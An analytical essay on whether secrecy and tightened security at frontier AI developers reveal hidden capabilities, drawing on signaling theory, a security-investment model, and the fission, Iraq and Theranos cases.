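The benefits can differ, though. Spence says in a footnote that education may bring returns besides higher wages, which belong in the calculation. Security also has a direct benefit, since it prevents theft. Suppose a measure costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. It pays for itself if the theft would cost the company more than $500 million. If every leading developer has that much to lose, all of them will buy the measure, and outsiders will learn nothing from it. A measure that cost $5 billion and reduced the risk by the same amount would make sense only for a company that thought it had at least $50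 billion at stake. The most informative measures are therefore those too expensive for an ordinary frontier developer to justify.

A company that buys security for this reason isn't trying to impress anyone. Similarly, Spence says students need not think of themselves as signaling when they get an education. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) uses the word "leak" for strategic information that a player gives away unintentionally. OpenAI's tenting, which became public through anonymous sources, looks like a leak in this sense.

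OpenAI's *Control Room*, by contrast, is an announcement. It describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI says it needs this system because its models are becoming more powerful and the risks are growing. That explanation can both reassure regulators and impress investors. Building the system presumably took a lot of work, but outsiders see only the description, which was easy to write, and they cannot test the 35-second claim.

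An anonymous source doesn't prove that a disclosure was unintended, because executives can authorize leaks. A deliberate announcement can also be informative. An observer who can't tell whether a disclosure was intended has to consider how easily the company could have staged or hidden the measure, and what it would have gained by doing either.

### Staged and hidden security

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which is about how AI developers show good intentions, places signals on a continuum from easy to nearly impossible to fake. The best signals are the hardest to fake. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is nearly impossible to fake as a signal of capability, because Anthropic could not have published a correct proof without having one. The Nobel Prize organization's page on the economist A. Michael Spence gives the example of companies that pay dividends to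 show that they are profitable, which a company that is losing money will struggle to keep doing.

Most security measures are easy to fake. An executive can tell a reporter about a secret project for free, and a few scanners cost little compared with training a model. OpenAI's reported transfer of a quarter of its production engineers to security would be much more expensive to do just for show.

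A company could still profit from staging a lockdown. If it is worth $100 billion and rumors of a secret model raise its value by 0.1%, it gains $100 million, twice the cost of the $50 million measure in the earlier example. The rumors may also attract recruits who want to work on the secret model. But a staged lockdown irritates staff, attracts spies, and may push rivals to work faster, and investors who bought shares because of it could sue. A company with a real capability can impress people more by demonstrating it. Staging is most tempting for a company with nothing to demonstrate, such as Theranos, the blood-testing firm that kept secret a device that did not work.

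There is no documented case of a frontier developer staging a lockdown, but the possibility raises the probability of seeing one at a company without the capability, which lowers the likelihood ratio. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted in 2023 that private AI companies may have different motives from their home governments. A foreign government might therefore interpret an American company's lockdown as a message from Washington when the company is actually trying to win over investors.

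Companies have stronger reasons to hide security measures than to stage them. Thieves can learn from a visible lockdown where to look, and rivals can learn that they may be behind. Security measures are also often easy to hide. An administrator can remove a thousand employees' access to a project's code without changing anything a visitor could see, whereas everyone who works in a building notices a new scanner on a door. A company with a valuable secret might therefore choose less visible measures, or guard everything strictly from the start so that nothing changes when it makes a breakthrough.

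Concealment can greatly weaken this evidence. Suppose that 80 percent of companies with the capability tighten their security, and 40 percent of the others do. If reporters uncover three quarters of the cases in both groups, they report tightened security at 60 percent of companies with the capability and 30 percent of the others, as in the original example. But if companies with the capability hide their measures well enough that reporters uncover only three eighths of their cases, the figure is 30 percent for both groups, and a report of tightened security is no evidence either way.

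Large computing sites are harder to hide than access lists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could verify AI agreements, concludes that a facility with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult to conceal. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. A huge data center is close to an index in Jervis's sense because a company can't fake one cheaply or easily keep it secret.

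But a data center shows how much computing power a company has, and a breakthrough in methods may not need much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. Observers can photograph a data center by satellite but have no similar way to detect a new algorithm, so they pay more attention to office security than it deserves.

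### What reaches the news

Reporters write about a lockdown because it is news, but they rarely write about a company that tightened its security gradually over five years, and almost never about one that changed nothing. Strict measures also give employees a reason to complain to reporters, since they can no longer talk to colleagues about their work.

A report of an escalation is equally strong evidence whether reporters uncover many escalations or few, as long as they uncover the same share at both kinds of company. If they uncovered only one in ten, reports would appear about 8 percent of companies with the capability and 4 percent of the others, and the ratio would still be 2. But a low reporting rate makes the absence of reports weaker evidence. When reporters uncover three quarters of escalations, hearing nothing lowers the probability that a company has the capability from 10 percent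 to about 6. When they uncover one in ten, the probability falls only to 9.6 percent, so a year without reports should give an observer almost no reassurance.

The more serious error is to underestimate how often companies without a breakthrough have lockdowns. Someone who knows about lockdowns only from the news may put the chance of an isolated, unexplained escalation at such a company at 5 percent when it is really 30. Using the 40 percent figure for companies that have the capability, the observer calculates a ratio of 8 when the true one is about 1.3, and concludes that the probability of a hidden capability is 47 percent when it should be 13.

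An observer who believes that companies tighten security only when they have secrets may never discover the mistake, because companies seldom announce afterwards that the added security protected nothing unusual. In another footnote, Spence describes employers in a similar position, whose beliefs about certain applicants go untested because those applicants never apply.

The news can also arrive years late. AsiaOne described staff warnings at OpenAI that became public about four years after the first was made, once the company had disclosed the recorder. Until then, an outsider trying to judge whether OpenAI's security had changed did not know how weak it had been at first.

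The number of companies also matters. If ten companies have no special capability and each has a 30 percent chance of a reported escalation in a given year, an average of three will make the news every year. Even isolated escalations with no known trigger, at a 5 percent annual chance per company, will occur about once every two years. Bayes' rule accounts for this if the inputs are right, but a reader who remembers the one striking case and forgets the nine quiet companies will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

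People also remember some kinds of evidence better than others. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how American and British leaders judged the intentions of the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. Yarhi-Milo concluded that leaders often relied on vivid information, such as their impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly actions. Intelligence agencies paid more attention to weapons, which they were used to counting. A sealed building with fingerprint readers is more vivid than the share of a company's hiring that goes to security, but the hiring share is better evidence of a change because anyone can compare it across companies and years.

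Another advantage of job postings and securities filings is that companies publish them whether or not a reporter is interested. More direct evidence would require access to the company. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including claims about AI models and how companies develop them. They were writing about treaties between states, but interviews are useful here too, because someone who has used an unreleased model can describe what it does. The observer then no longer has to guess how often companies without such a model tighten security.

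## Fission, Iraq and Theranos as tests of reading secrecy

In a few historical cases, outsiders inferred a capability from secrecy and later found out whether they were right. In 1942 a Soviet physicist noticed that papers on nuclear physics had vanished from foreign journals and concluded, correctly, that the West was working on an atomic bomb. In 2002 American intelligence agencies took Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as a sign that it was hiding banned weapons, but it had none. Investors in Theranos, the blood-testing company, accepted its secrecy as normal protection for a valuable invention, but the invention did not work.

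### The silence about fission

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. This chain reaction can run a power station or, if it is fast enough, make a bomb explode. After German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, scientists discussed its uses openly. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how people responded to the discovery, describes how the discussion spread to newspapers, magazines and radio.

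Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep fission research quiet. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on private papers and interviews, shows how hard this was. In January 1939 Szilard raised the idea with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would happen and considered publication basic to scientific morality. By mid-March both men had helped show that fission releases neutrons. They estimated about two each time, which made a chain reaction just about possible. Szilard and a colleague pressed Fermi to hold back the results. Fermi gave way to the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the papers.

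Szilard's friends then cabled Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. They proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals wait to print them. Joliot's group refused because they doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and if others published first, they might lose the funding they needed for nuclear power research. They had also read a news report wrongly suggesting that an American team had already announced the key result. On April 22 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which helped start official research programs in Britain and Germany. The Columbia group published too.

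American physicists stopped publishing openly on fission only in the summer of 1940. In June two physicists at Berkeley reported making neptunium, a step on the way to plutonium, without realizing its relevance to bombs. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who would circulate the sensitive ones privately and publish them later under their original dates. With France collapsing, the editors agreed. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, without government participation.

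Georgy Flyorov was unusually well placed to notice the secrecy around fission research, because he and a colleague had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. They published a note about it in the *Physical Review*, but no American responded. In 1942 Flyorov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research and build a bomb.

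Flyorov found that one of the most exciting subjects in physics had disappeared from the journals, and he knew which people should have been writing about it. An innocent explanation was that the war had drawn many physicists into radar and other military work, but that would have reduced the number of papers on every subject rather than eliminating one.

Flyorov was right that the Americans had a bomb project, but he could infer less from the silence in the journals than it seems in hindsight. In the spring of 1942 the Americans were trying to build a bomb but had not yet produced a chain reaction, which they managed that December. The silence was evidence of an effort that could still have failed. A reader of the journals in late 1940 would have seen much the same gap, though there was no serious American bomb project at the time. Weart describes the US government's uranium committee in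 the spring of 1940 as all but inactive, and the physicists censored themselves mainly because they feared what Germany might do with their results.

Moscow had other information besides Flyorov's letter, which popular accounts sometimes credit with starting the Soviet bomb program. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had set up a commission on uranium in 1940. In February 1941 Maslov, in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, told the defense commissar that published research, most of it foreign, suggested that a chain reaction was feasible. By the autumn of 1941 Soviet spies in London had reported that a British committee thought a uranium bomb could be built. Even so, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, thought atomic bombs would matter relatively little in a full-scale war, according to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*.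 In September 1942, several months after the letter, Stalin's government ordered work on uranium to resume. It recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, by which time intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project.

The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin, quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, recalled that American silence about the 1940 discovery was "one of the foundations" of Moscow's belief in a US bomb project. But Moscow did not rely on the silence alone. Its spies had documents, and Flyorov could explain to a government of non-physicists why the missing papers mattered.

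### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations would not lift trade sanctions until Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it sent inspectors to check. Iraqi officials hid documents and equipment from them, and in 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating altogether. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, had mobile factories for biological weapons, and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no such programs and no substantial stockpiles. *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report on the mistake, says that the main assessments were "all wrong."

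The agencies had made the opposite mistake twelve years earlier. In November 1990 they estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq did have one and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. This experience influenced their later assessments. Time summed up the CIA's own explanation as, roughly, that the agency believed Saddam Hussein was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before.

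It was reasonable to suspect Saddam, and the commission did not fault the agencies for that. But they came to treat almost anything Iraq did as confirmation. Iraq had been buying aluminum tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called the explanation a cover story. Several human sources said Iraq had no such weapons left, and intelligence officers dismissed this as disinformation. When Iraq let the inspectors back in during 2002, the agencies took it partly as a sign that Saddam was confident he could hide things from the inspectors.

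Treating both obstruction of inspectors and cooperation with them as signs of hidden weapons breaks a basic rule of evidence. If obstruction makes hidden weapons more probable, then cooperation has to make them less probable, at least a little. An analyst who would become more suspicious either way has no reason to wait to see which happens, and learns nothing from finding out.

Saddam had ordered large stocks of undeclared weapons destroyed in July 1991. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew that he had halted the programs. His generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002, when war was close, and some commanders still believed that Iraq had chemical weapons in reserve. The regime's secrecy had kept the people who would have used these weapons from knowing that Iraq lacked them.

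*Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the Duelfer report, attributes the Iraqi government's suspicious behavior, when it had so little to hide, to Saddam's conflicting aims. The report came from the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country after the invasion. In its account, Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and he still regarded Iran as the main enemy. He wanted the sanctions lifted, which required showing that the weapons were gone, but he did not want Iran to see how weak Iraq had become. He pursued both aims and never resolved the conflict between them.

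Saddam gave a similar account to the FBI after his capture. Battle published records of twenty interviews and five conversations in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (2009). Saddam said in June 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about what the United States would do if he kept the inspectors out, according to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*.

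The evidence for the famous claim that Saddam was bluffing about having weapons is fairly weak. It comes largely from prisoners who faced prosecution, and the Survey Group itself reported that he never discussed deception as a policy. His government also said repeatedly in public that the weapons were gone, which would have undermined a bluff. He may instead have been protecting himself. Inspectors looking for hidden documents wanted access to the security services that guarded him, and he had good reason to think the inspectors passed what they learned to Washington.

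Iraq also had little to gain from disclosure. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), argues that new revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, but that continued denial also kept them in place. In 1995, after a senior defector left the country, Iraq handed over a large collection of weapons documents, and the inspectors took them as proof that it had been hiding things all along. The leadership also could not fully control its officials. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for a talk on the same research, they went on acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation that August.

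All these motives would apply equally to a country without weapons, so obstruction was only weak evidence that Iraq had them. The agencies could have seen this by asking how an Iraq without weapons would behave. The commission found that in twelve years they did not produce a single analysis of the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his stocks. They also had little new information to correct them. A later review for the CIA found that the prewar analysis relied heavily on material from before late 1998.

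### The laboratory at Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its machines could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion. Former employees said the company kept its teams apart, discouraged them from discussing their work, controlled who could enter its laboratories, and made staff and visitors sign strict confidentiality agreements. Theranos published almost no data that other scientists could check. Holmes said that larger companies would otherwise copy the invention, but a founder with a real invention would have given the same explanation.

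The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out what Theranos had been hiding when it sued the company, Holmes and former president Ramesh Balwani in March 2018. Theranos had used its own analyzer for only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it offered. It ran most of the others on established manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified, or sent them to outside laboratories. It had raised more than $700 million, partly by telling investors that it would take in over $100 million in 2014, a year in which it took in a little over $100,000.

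Holmes settled that case without admitting or denying the allegations, so fraud was not proved until the criminal trials. In January 2022 a federal jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against them. It acquitted her of the patient-related charges on which it reached a verdict. Another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts that July.

At her trial, Holmes testified that Theranos had not told its business partners about the modified commercial machines because the modifications were a trade secret. That may have been partly true, since its engineers had found a way to run small samples on equipment designed for larger ones. But Theranos most needed to hide its dependence on other companies' machines. The restrictions were real, and they were valuable to the company because they kept customers and investors from learning of that dependence.

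Outside specialists could doubt Theranos without seeing inside its laboratory. In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, pointed out in the medical journal *JAMA* that information about Theranos had appeared in newspapers and magazines but not in the peer-reviewed biomedical literature. A company with a working test can publish a comparison of its results with a standard laboratory's without revealing how its machine works, so Theranos's fear of copycats could not explain why it had not done so.

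Many of the largest investors were wealthy families with no background in laboratory medicine, including the Waltons and the DeVoses. But specialists who relied on what the company told them could be fooled too. Partner Fund Management, a hedge fund with health-care specialists, invested about $96 million, and one of the counts on which the jury convicted Holmes concerned its money.

### Why one inference worked and two failed

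| | Fission | Iraq | Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the secrecy break with a norm of openness? | Yes. Physicists had published freely until 1940 | No. The regime was secretive about nearly everything | Partly. Startups keep secrets, but makers of medical tests usually publish data |
| Could outside experts judge what was missing? | Yes, if they knew the field as Flyorov did | Only in part. Inspectors could search sites, but few people knew of the decision to disarm | Yes, but many investors did not ask them |
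| Did the secretive side gain from seeming capable? | No. American physicists hoped nobody would notice | Yes, against Iran, though it also kept sanctions in place | Yes, in investment and contracts |
| Was the inferred capability real? | The project was, but it had no bomb yet | No | No |

Flyorov's inference relied mainly on the norm of openness among physicists. Even Fermi and Joliot, who both feared Hitler, had resisted secrecy in 1939, so physicists were very unlikely to stop publishing on a whole subject unless something serious had happened. Silence was therefore far more probable with a military purpose behind it than without one. Saddam's government, by contrast, routinely hid its leader's movements and the workings of its security services, so further secrecy was weak evidence about what it was hiding.

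Theranos's silence also broke with a norm, but it was a sign of weakness. American physicists stopped publishing after building a long record of experiments that other laboratories had repeated. Theranos never had such a record, and used secrecy to excuse the lack of one. Silence from a group that has already shown good results is a reason to ask what it has found, but silence from one that has shown nothing should make an observer less confident that there is anything to find.

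The incentives also differed. American physicists in 1942 had nothing to gain from spreading a rumor about a bomb, which might have spurred the Germans on, so Flyorov did not have to worry that their silence was staged to mislead him. Analysts of Iraq and investors in Theranos did have to worry about being misled, and the investors had the more obvious warning because the company was asking them for money.

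Frontier AI developers share features with all of these cases. Like the physicists, they have a track record. Anyone can test the models they release, so they are unlikely to be hiding a lack of working technology, as Theranos was. Researchers at rival companies also know the field well enough to notice when a competitor stops discussing a particular method. But the leading developers had already cut back on publishing their methods before the recent tightening, so a new silence is much less noticeable than it was in 1942. They also raise money from investors who are impressed by the idea of a powerful unreleased model.

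These three cases can't be used to estimate how often such inferences succeed. Reading secrecy failed in two of them, but people remember all three for their consequences. Cases where a topic vanished from the journals because researchers got bored with it, or where a secretive startup's product turned out to be fairly good, get less attention. It is also easy to pick out the conditions that mattered once the outcome is known. Three cases settle little when even the same government, Iraq's, hid a real nuclear program in 1990 and the lack of one in 2002. A fairer test would begin with, say, every medical startup that refused to publish its data in a given year, and count how many had a device that worked.

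## Four reasons a company tightens security

Security takes money and time, so an AI company has to decide how much of it to buy. The company may buy more because it has more to lose, because thieves are trying harder, because security has become cheaper, or because someone outside the company requires it. A new capability affects only the first of these reasons, and many other things can also give the company more to lose.

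### How much security is worth buying

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb worked out how much an organization should spend to protect a given set of information. The model below simplifies their approach.

A company chooses a level of security effort, s, and each unit of effort costs c. V is what the company would lose in a theft. T is the strength of the threat, measured as the chance of a theft in a given year if the company had no security at all. Effort reduces that chance to Te^(−ks), where k is how well each unit works. The company wants to make this total as small as possible:

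cs + TVe^(−ks)

The first term is the price of the security, and the second is the loss the company still has to expect.

Suppose a theft would cost $1 billion, the chance of one without security is 20 percent, a unit of effort costs $1 million, and k is 0.05. With no security, the company expects to lose $200 million a year. The first unit of effort costs $1 million and saves nearly $10 million. Each further unit saves a little less, because there is less left to save. The company should stop when one more unit would save only what it costs. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later introduction to Gordon and Loeb's model, puts the best level of spending at the same point, where marginal benefit equals marginal cost. In symbols:

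kTVe^(−ks) = c

Solving for s gives the best level of effort:

s* = ln(kTV/c) / k

In the example, kTV/c is 10, so s* is ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 units. The company spends $46 million and cuts the chance of a theft from 20 percent to 2 percent. (If kTV were smaller than c, even the first unit would cost more than it saved, and the company would buy none.)

| What changes | Best effort (units) | Spending | Remaining chance of theft |
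|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.1 | $46.1 million | 2% |
| V doubles, to $2 billion | 59.9 | $59.9 million | 1% |
| T doubles, to 40% | 59.9 | $59.9 million | 2% |
| c halves, to $0.5 million | 59.9 | $30.0 million | 1% |

Doubling the value, doubling the threat and halving the cost each add ln(2)/k, or 13.9 units. An outsider who counted every lock, guard and access list therefore couldn't tell which change had happened. Seeing the company's accounts would help a little, because when security gets cheaper, the company gets more of it while spending less. But the outsider still couldn't tell a rise in value from a rise in threat, because doubling either leads to the same effort and the same spending.

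A security budget does give a rough minimum for TV, the loss a company expects without security. In this model, the company should spend a share of that loss equal to ln(x)/x, where x is kTV/c. That share is never more than 1/e, about 37 percent, and the same ceiling holds for a wide range of cases in Gordon and Loeb's model. So if a company sensibly spends $100 million a year on security, it must expect to lose at least $272 million a year without it. That could mean a 27 percent chance of losing $1 billion or a 2.7 percent chance of losing $10 billion. But the ceiling depends on how quickly extra effort stops reducing the risk, and other researchers have constructed examples in which a company should spend half of the expected loss or more.

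Because of the logarithm, doubling effort from 46 units to 92 would require the value or the threat to be ten times as large. A company that doubles its precautions within a year has therefore either seen an enormous change or had too little security to begin with. OpenAI's employees had complained for years that the company's security was too weak. V and T in the model are also the company's own estimates. A company can underestimate a threat for years and correct the mistake in a week, and its security will then jump even though neither the threat nor anything it owns has changed.

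An outside obligation works differently because it sets a minimum. Suppose a large customer requires every supplier to put 50 units of effort into security. The company at 46 has to do more, while a company with twice as much to lose is already at 60 and changes nothing. An outsider who took tightening as a sign of a valuable secret would pick the company with less to protect. If the customer required 70 units, both companies would end up at 70 and look the same. Some developers' own policies also set minimums, but those depend on what a model can do.

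### Thieves, spies and recruiters

Most of the events that companies or reporters have linked to tighter security are about the threat. The best known is DeepSeek's release of a rival model in January 2025, after which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a summary of a July 2025 Financial Times article, quotes a person close to OpenAI's security team saying the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous."

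Distillation is a poor explanation for fingerprint scanners. A company that distills a model needs only the model's answers, which it can collect from another country through the same interface as any customer. It doesn't need access to OpenAI's offices, code or project codenames. OpenAI did add measures against distillation, according to OODA Loop, but restricting access to offices and projects would not have prevented it.

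DeepSeek could still have led OpenAI to tighten its internal security. A rival willing to copy a model on a large scale might also be willing to pay an employee for secrets, so OpenAI may have decided that everything it owned was at greater risk. Or its security team may have already wanted the new controls, and DeepSeek made them easier to justify to staff. Neither explanation requires OpenAI to have had anything new to protect. If anything, DeepSeek's model made OpenAI's existing methods less valuable, because it showed that a competitor could get similar results.

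DeepSeek also can't have started the clampdown, which was under way in 2024. When the measures became public, Wilkins suggested two other explanations in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. One was a $200 million contract that OpenAI had signed with the US Department of Defense about a month earlier. The other was Meta's campaign to hire OpenAI's researchers, some of whom were reportedly offered signing bonuses as high as nine figures. Researchers who leave take what they know with them, so a company that expects to lose some has good reason to limit how much each of them learns. But both events came about a year after OpenAI began to restrict access to projects, so they could explain only the measures it added in the summer of 2025. The individual measures aren't dated precisely enough to show which ones those were.

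Linwei Ding was arrested in March 2024, early enough that the case could have influenced OpenAI's decision to compartmentalize a few months later. In the first indictment, prosecutors charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets from Google. They alleged that he was secretly working for two Chinese companies at the time, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. He was convicted almost two years later, but other companies could learn from the case immediately because the department described the alleged method on the day of the arrest. American authorities also warned technology startups in 2024 that China and other adversaries were trying harder to get their data. No source connects the arrest or the warning to OpenAI's decision, but both gave any AI company reason to think the threat had grown.

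Every company learns of a prosecution like Ding's on the same day, so such a case can help explain why several companies tighten security at about the same time. It doesn't explain well why one company would do so alone.

The recorder found at OpenAI was a threat to one company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's staff found the device on September 30, 2026, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, where someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed an engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI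 conference room* (2026). Federal agents arrested him on October 9.

Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit the engineer for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). They have not shown that he was a spy. He pleaded not guilty, and at a bail hearing on November 24 the judge said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors answered that the defense had no grounds to assume their investigation was over, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审*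 (2026). The trial is due to begin in January 2027. Prosecutors have asked the court to return him to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

Even a conviction would not show that OpenAI had an extraordinary model. FBI Director Kash Patel described the target as the company's "super intelligence technology." But executives also used the room to discuss product plans, business deals and relations with governments, and the complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

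Other companies also had reason to react to the case. By October 14, a day after prosecutors made the charge public, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) had reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers thought AI companies in general needed tighter controls on what employees can access.

OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, before anyone had planted the recorder, so the recorder cannot explain that move. AsiaOne reported the move in November, in an article that opens with the recorder, and its readers could easily have taken the move for a response to the device.

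### Cheaper security

The cost of security has probably fallen, though there is less evidence for this than there is about the threat. OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the recorder and work out which employee had planted it. Software that can read access logs lets a company monitor far more activity than human investigators could check. An experienced security chief can also get more done for the same money. In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security, according to Constantin.

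Better tools can lead a company to use fewer security measures. If each unit of effort in the example were twice as effective (k = 0.1), the best level of effort would fall from 46 units to 30, and the remaining chance of a theft would still halve. A company with very good monitoring software might need fewer guards and closed rooms than its rivals, so its security would look looser to a visitor.

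### Commercial reasons and physical danger

One reason to tighten security is to protect user data. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes charges that company insiders gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users. AI companies hold records of people's conversations with their models, which can be more personal than anything in a Twitter account. They would need to guard against this kind of insider even if their models were mediocre.

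The possibility of a lawsuit is another commercial reason. US law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Access lists and locked doors therefore give a company evidence to use in court if it sues a former employee or if prosecutors bring a case like Ding's.

Selling shares to the public can give a company reasons both to tighten security and to delay doing so. Anthropic did so in November 2026, and OpenAI was planning to. Theft of the same model may cost a company more after the sale than before, because its new shareholders can sue. But adding security might also complicate the two companies' plans to sell shares, according to AsiaOne. In the terms of the model, a listing can raise both V and c. One company might tighten its security beforehand to reassure investors, while another might put the work off until afterwards. An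 upcoming listing is therefore not enough to predict what a company will do, but it can explain tighter security without a new AI model.

Customers can also set security conditions. Wilkins speculated that the US government might be imposing stricter computer standards on technology companies as they became more involved with the military, and gave OpenAI's defense contract as an example. Such standards would be a minimum set from outside the company, like the one in the model. But Wilkins cited no security terms from the contract, so this explanation is possible but undocumented.

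The danger to staff is much better documented. Shortly after 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, police went to the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, officers detained a 20-year-old man who had reportedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters (AP, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempting to kill Altman and a security guard. According to court documents cited in 2 News' *OpenAI Fire Arrest* (2026), he opposed AI and had a list of other AI executives.

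After an attack like this, any well-known AI company has reason to add guards and control its entrances, whatever is on its servers. These measures stop both arsonists and spies, so observers can't tell which threat the company was worried about.

### What the kind of measure can reveal

Although the total amount of security cannot separate value from threat, a comparison between two projects at the same company sometimes can. Call the projects A and B. If thieves are equally likely to go after either, and protecting either costs the same, the difference in effort is:

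s_A − s_B = ln(V_A/V_B) / k

The difference in security between the two projects depends only on their relative value, not on the threat or the cost of security. Suppose each project is worth $1 billion and the company protects each with 46 units of effort. If the threat quadruples, from 20 percent to 80 percent, the company raises both projects to 74 units. If project A becomes four times as valuable instead, the company raises A to 74 and leaves B at 46. A's security rises by the same amount in both cases, so an outsider has to look at B as well to tell them apart.

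As a rule of thumb, a company that closes one project to most of its staff probably considers that project especially valuable, while a company that installs turnstiles for a whole building is probably responding to a general threat.

Outsiders later learned enough about two security measures at OpenAI to test the rule. One is the 2024 restriction on Strawberry, the project that became o1. The rule implies that OpenAI considered Strawberry more valuable than the work it left open, which was almost certainly true, since o1 was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. This is an easy test, though, because people remember Strawberry for the famous product it led to, and OpenAI may have restricted other projects that came to nothing. The restriction also became public only in July 2025, too late for outsiders to predict o1 from it.

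The camera in the conference room is a counterexample. It covered only that room, so an outsider applying the rule would have concluded that something there had become more valuable. The conversations there were valuable, but there is no sign that they had become more so since September. OpenAI installed the camera because it had found a recorder, which meant that this room faced a greater threat than the others. The comparison works only if the threat is the same for both, so it fails whenever a company knows that a thief has already targeted one of them.

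Meta's closed building for its Superintelligence Lab passes the test but adds little information. Meta seems to value the lab more than the work in its other buildings, but the size of the bonuses it offered had already made that clear. A company that pays so much for a rival's researchers may well be trying to catch up. The building could be protecting the know-how they brought with them, or plans for models that do not exist yet. The rule compares a company's projects only with each other, so it can identify the most valuable one even at a company that is behind all of its competitors.

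A general security measure is weak evidence that no single project has become more valuable, because a company may guard a whole building to protect one project that it can't easily separate from the rest. OpenAI's shared code repository presented the same problem in software. To protect one sensitive project in it, the company had to either move that project out or restrict the repository for everyone. OpenAI's turnstiles could be a response to a general threat, since a man had threatened to burn down its headquarters in April 2026, but their installation date is unknown, so they may be older than the threat. OpenAI also had tented spaces, which suggest that it was protecting particular projects at the same time.

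Tight security around one project can also mislead an observer, because some projects are easier to restrict than others. A company can limit access to a new project with twenty people without much disruption, but limiting access to one that half its engineers rely on would halt much of its work. Companies may therefore restrict small, new projects and leave more valuable ones open. A contract may also require secrecy for only one project, or a company may isolate a model because it is worried about what the model might do, rather than about theft.

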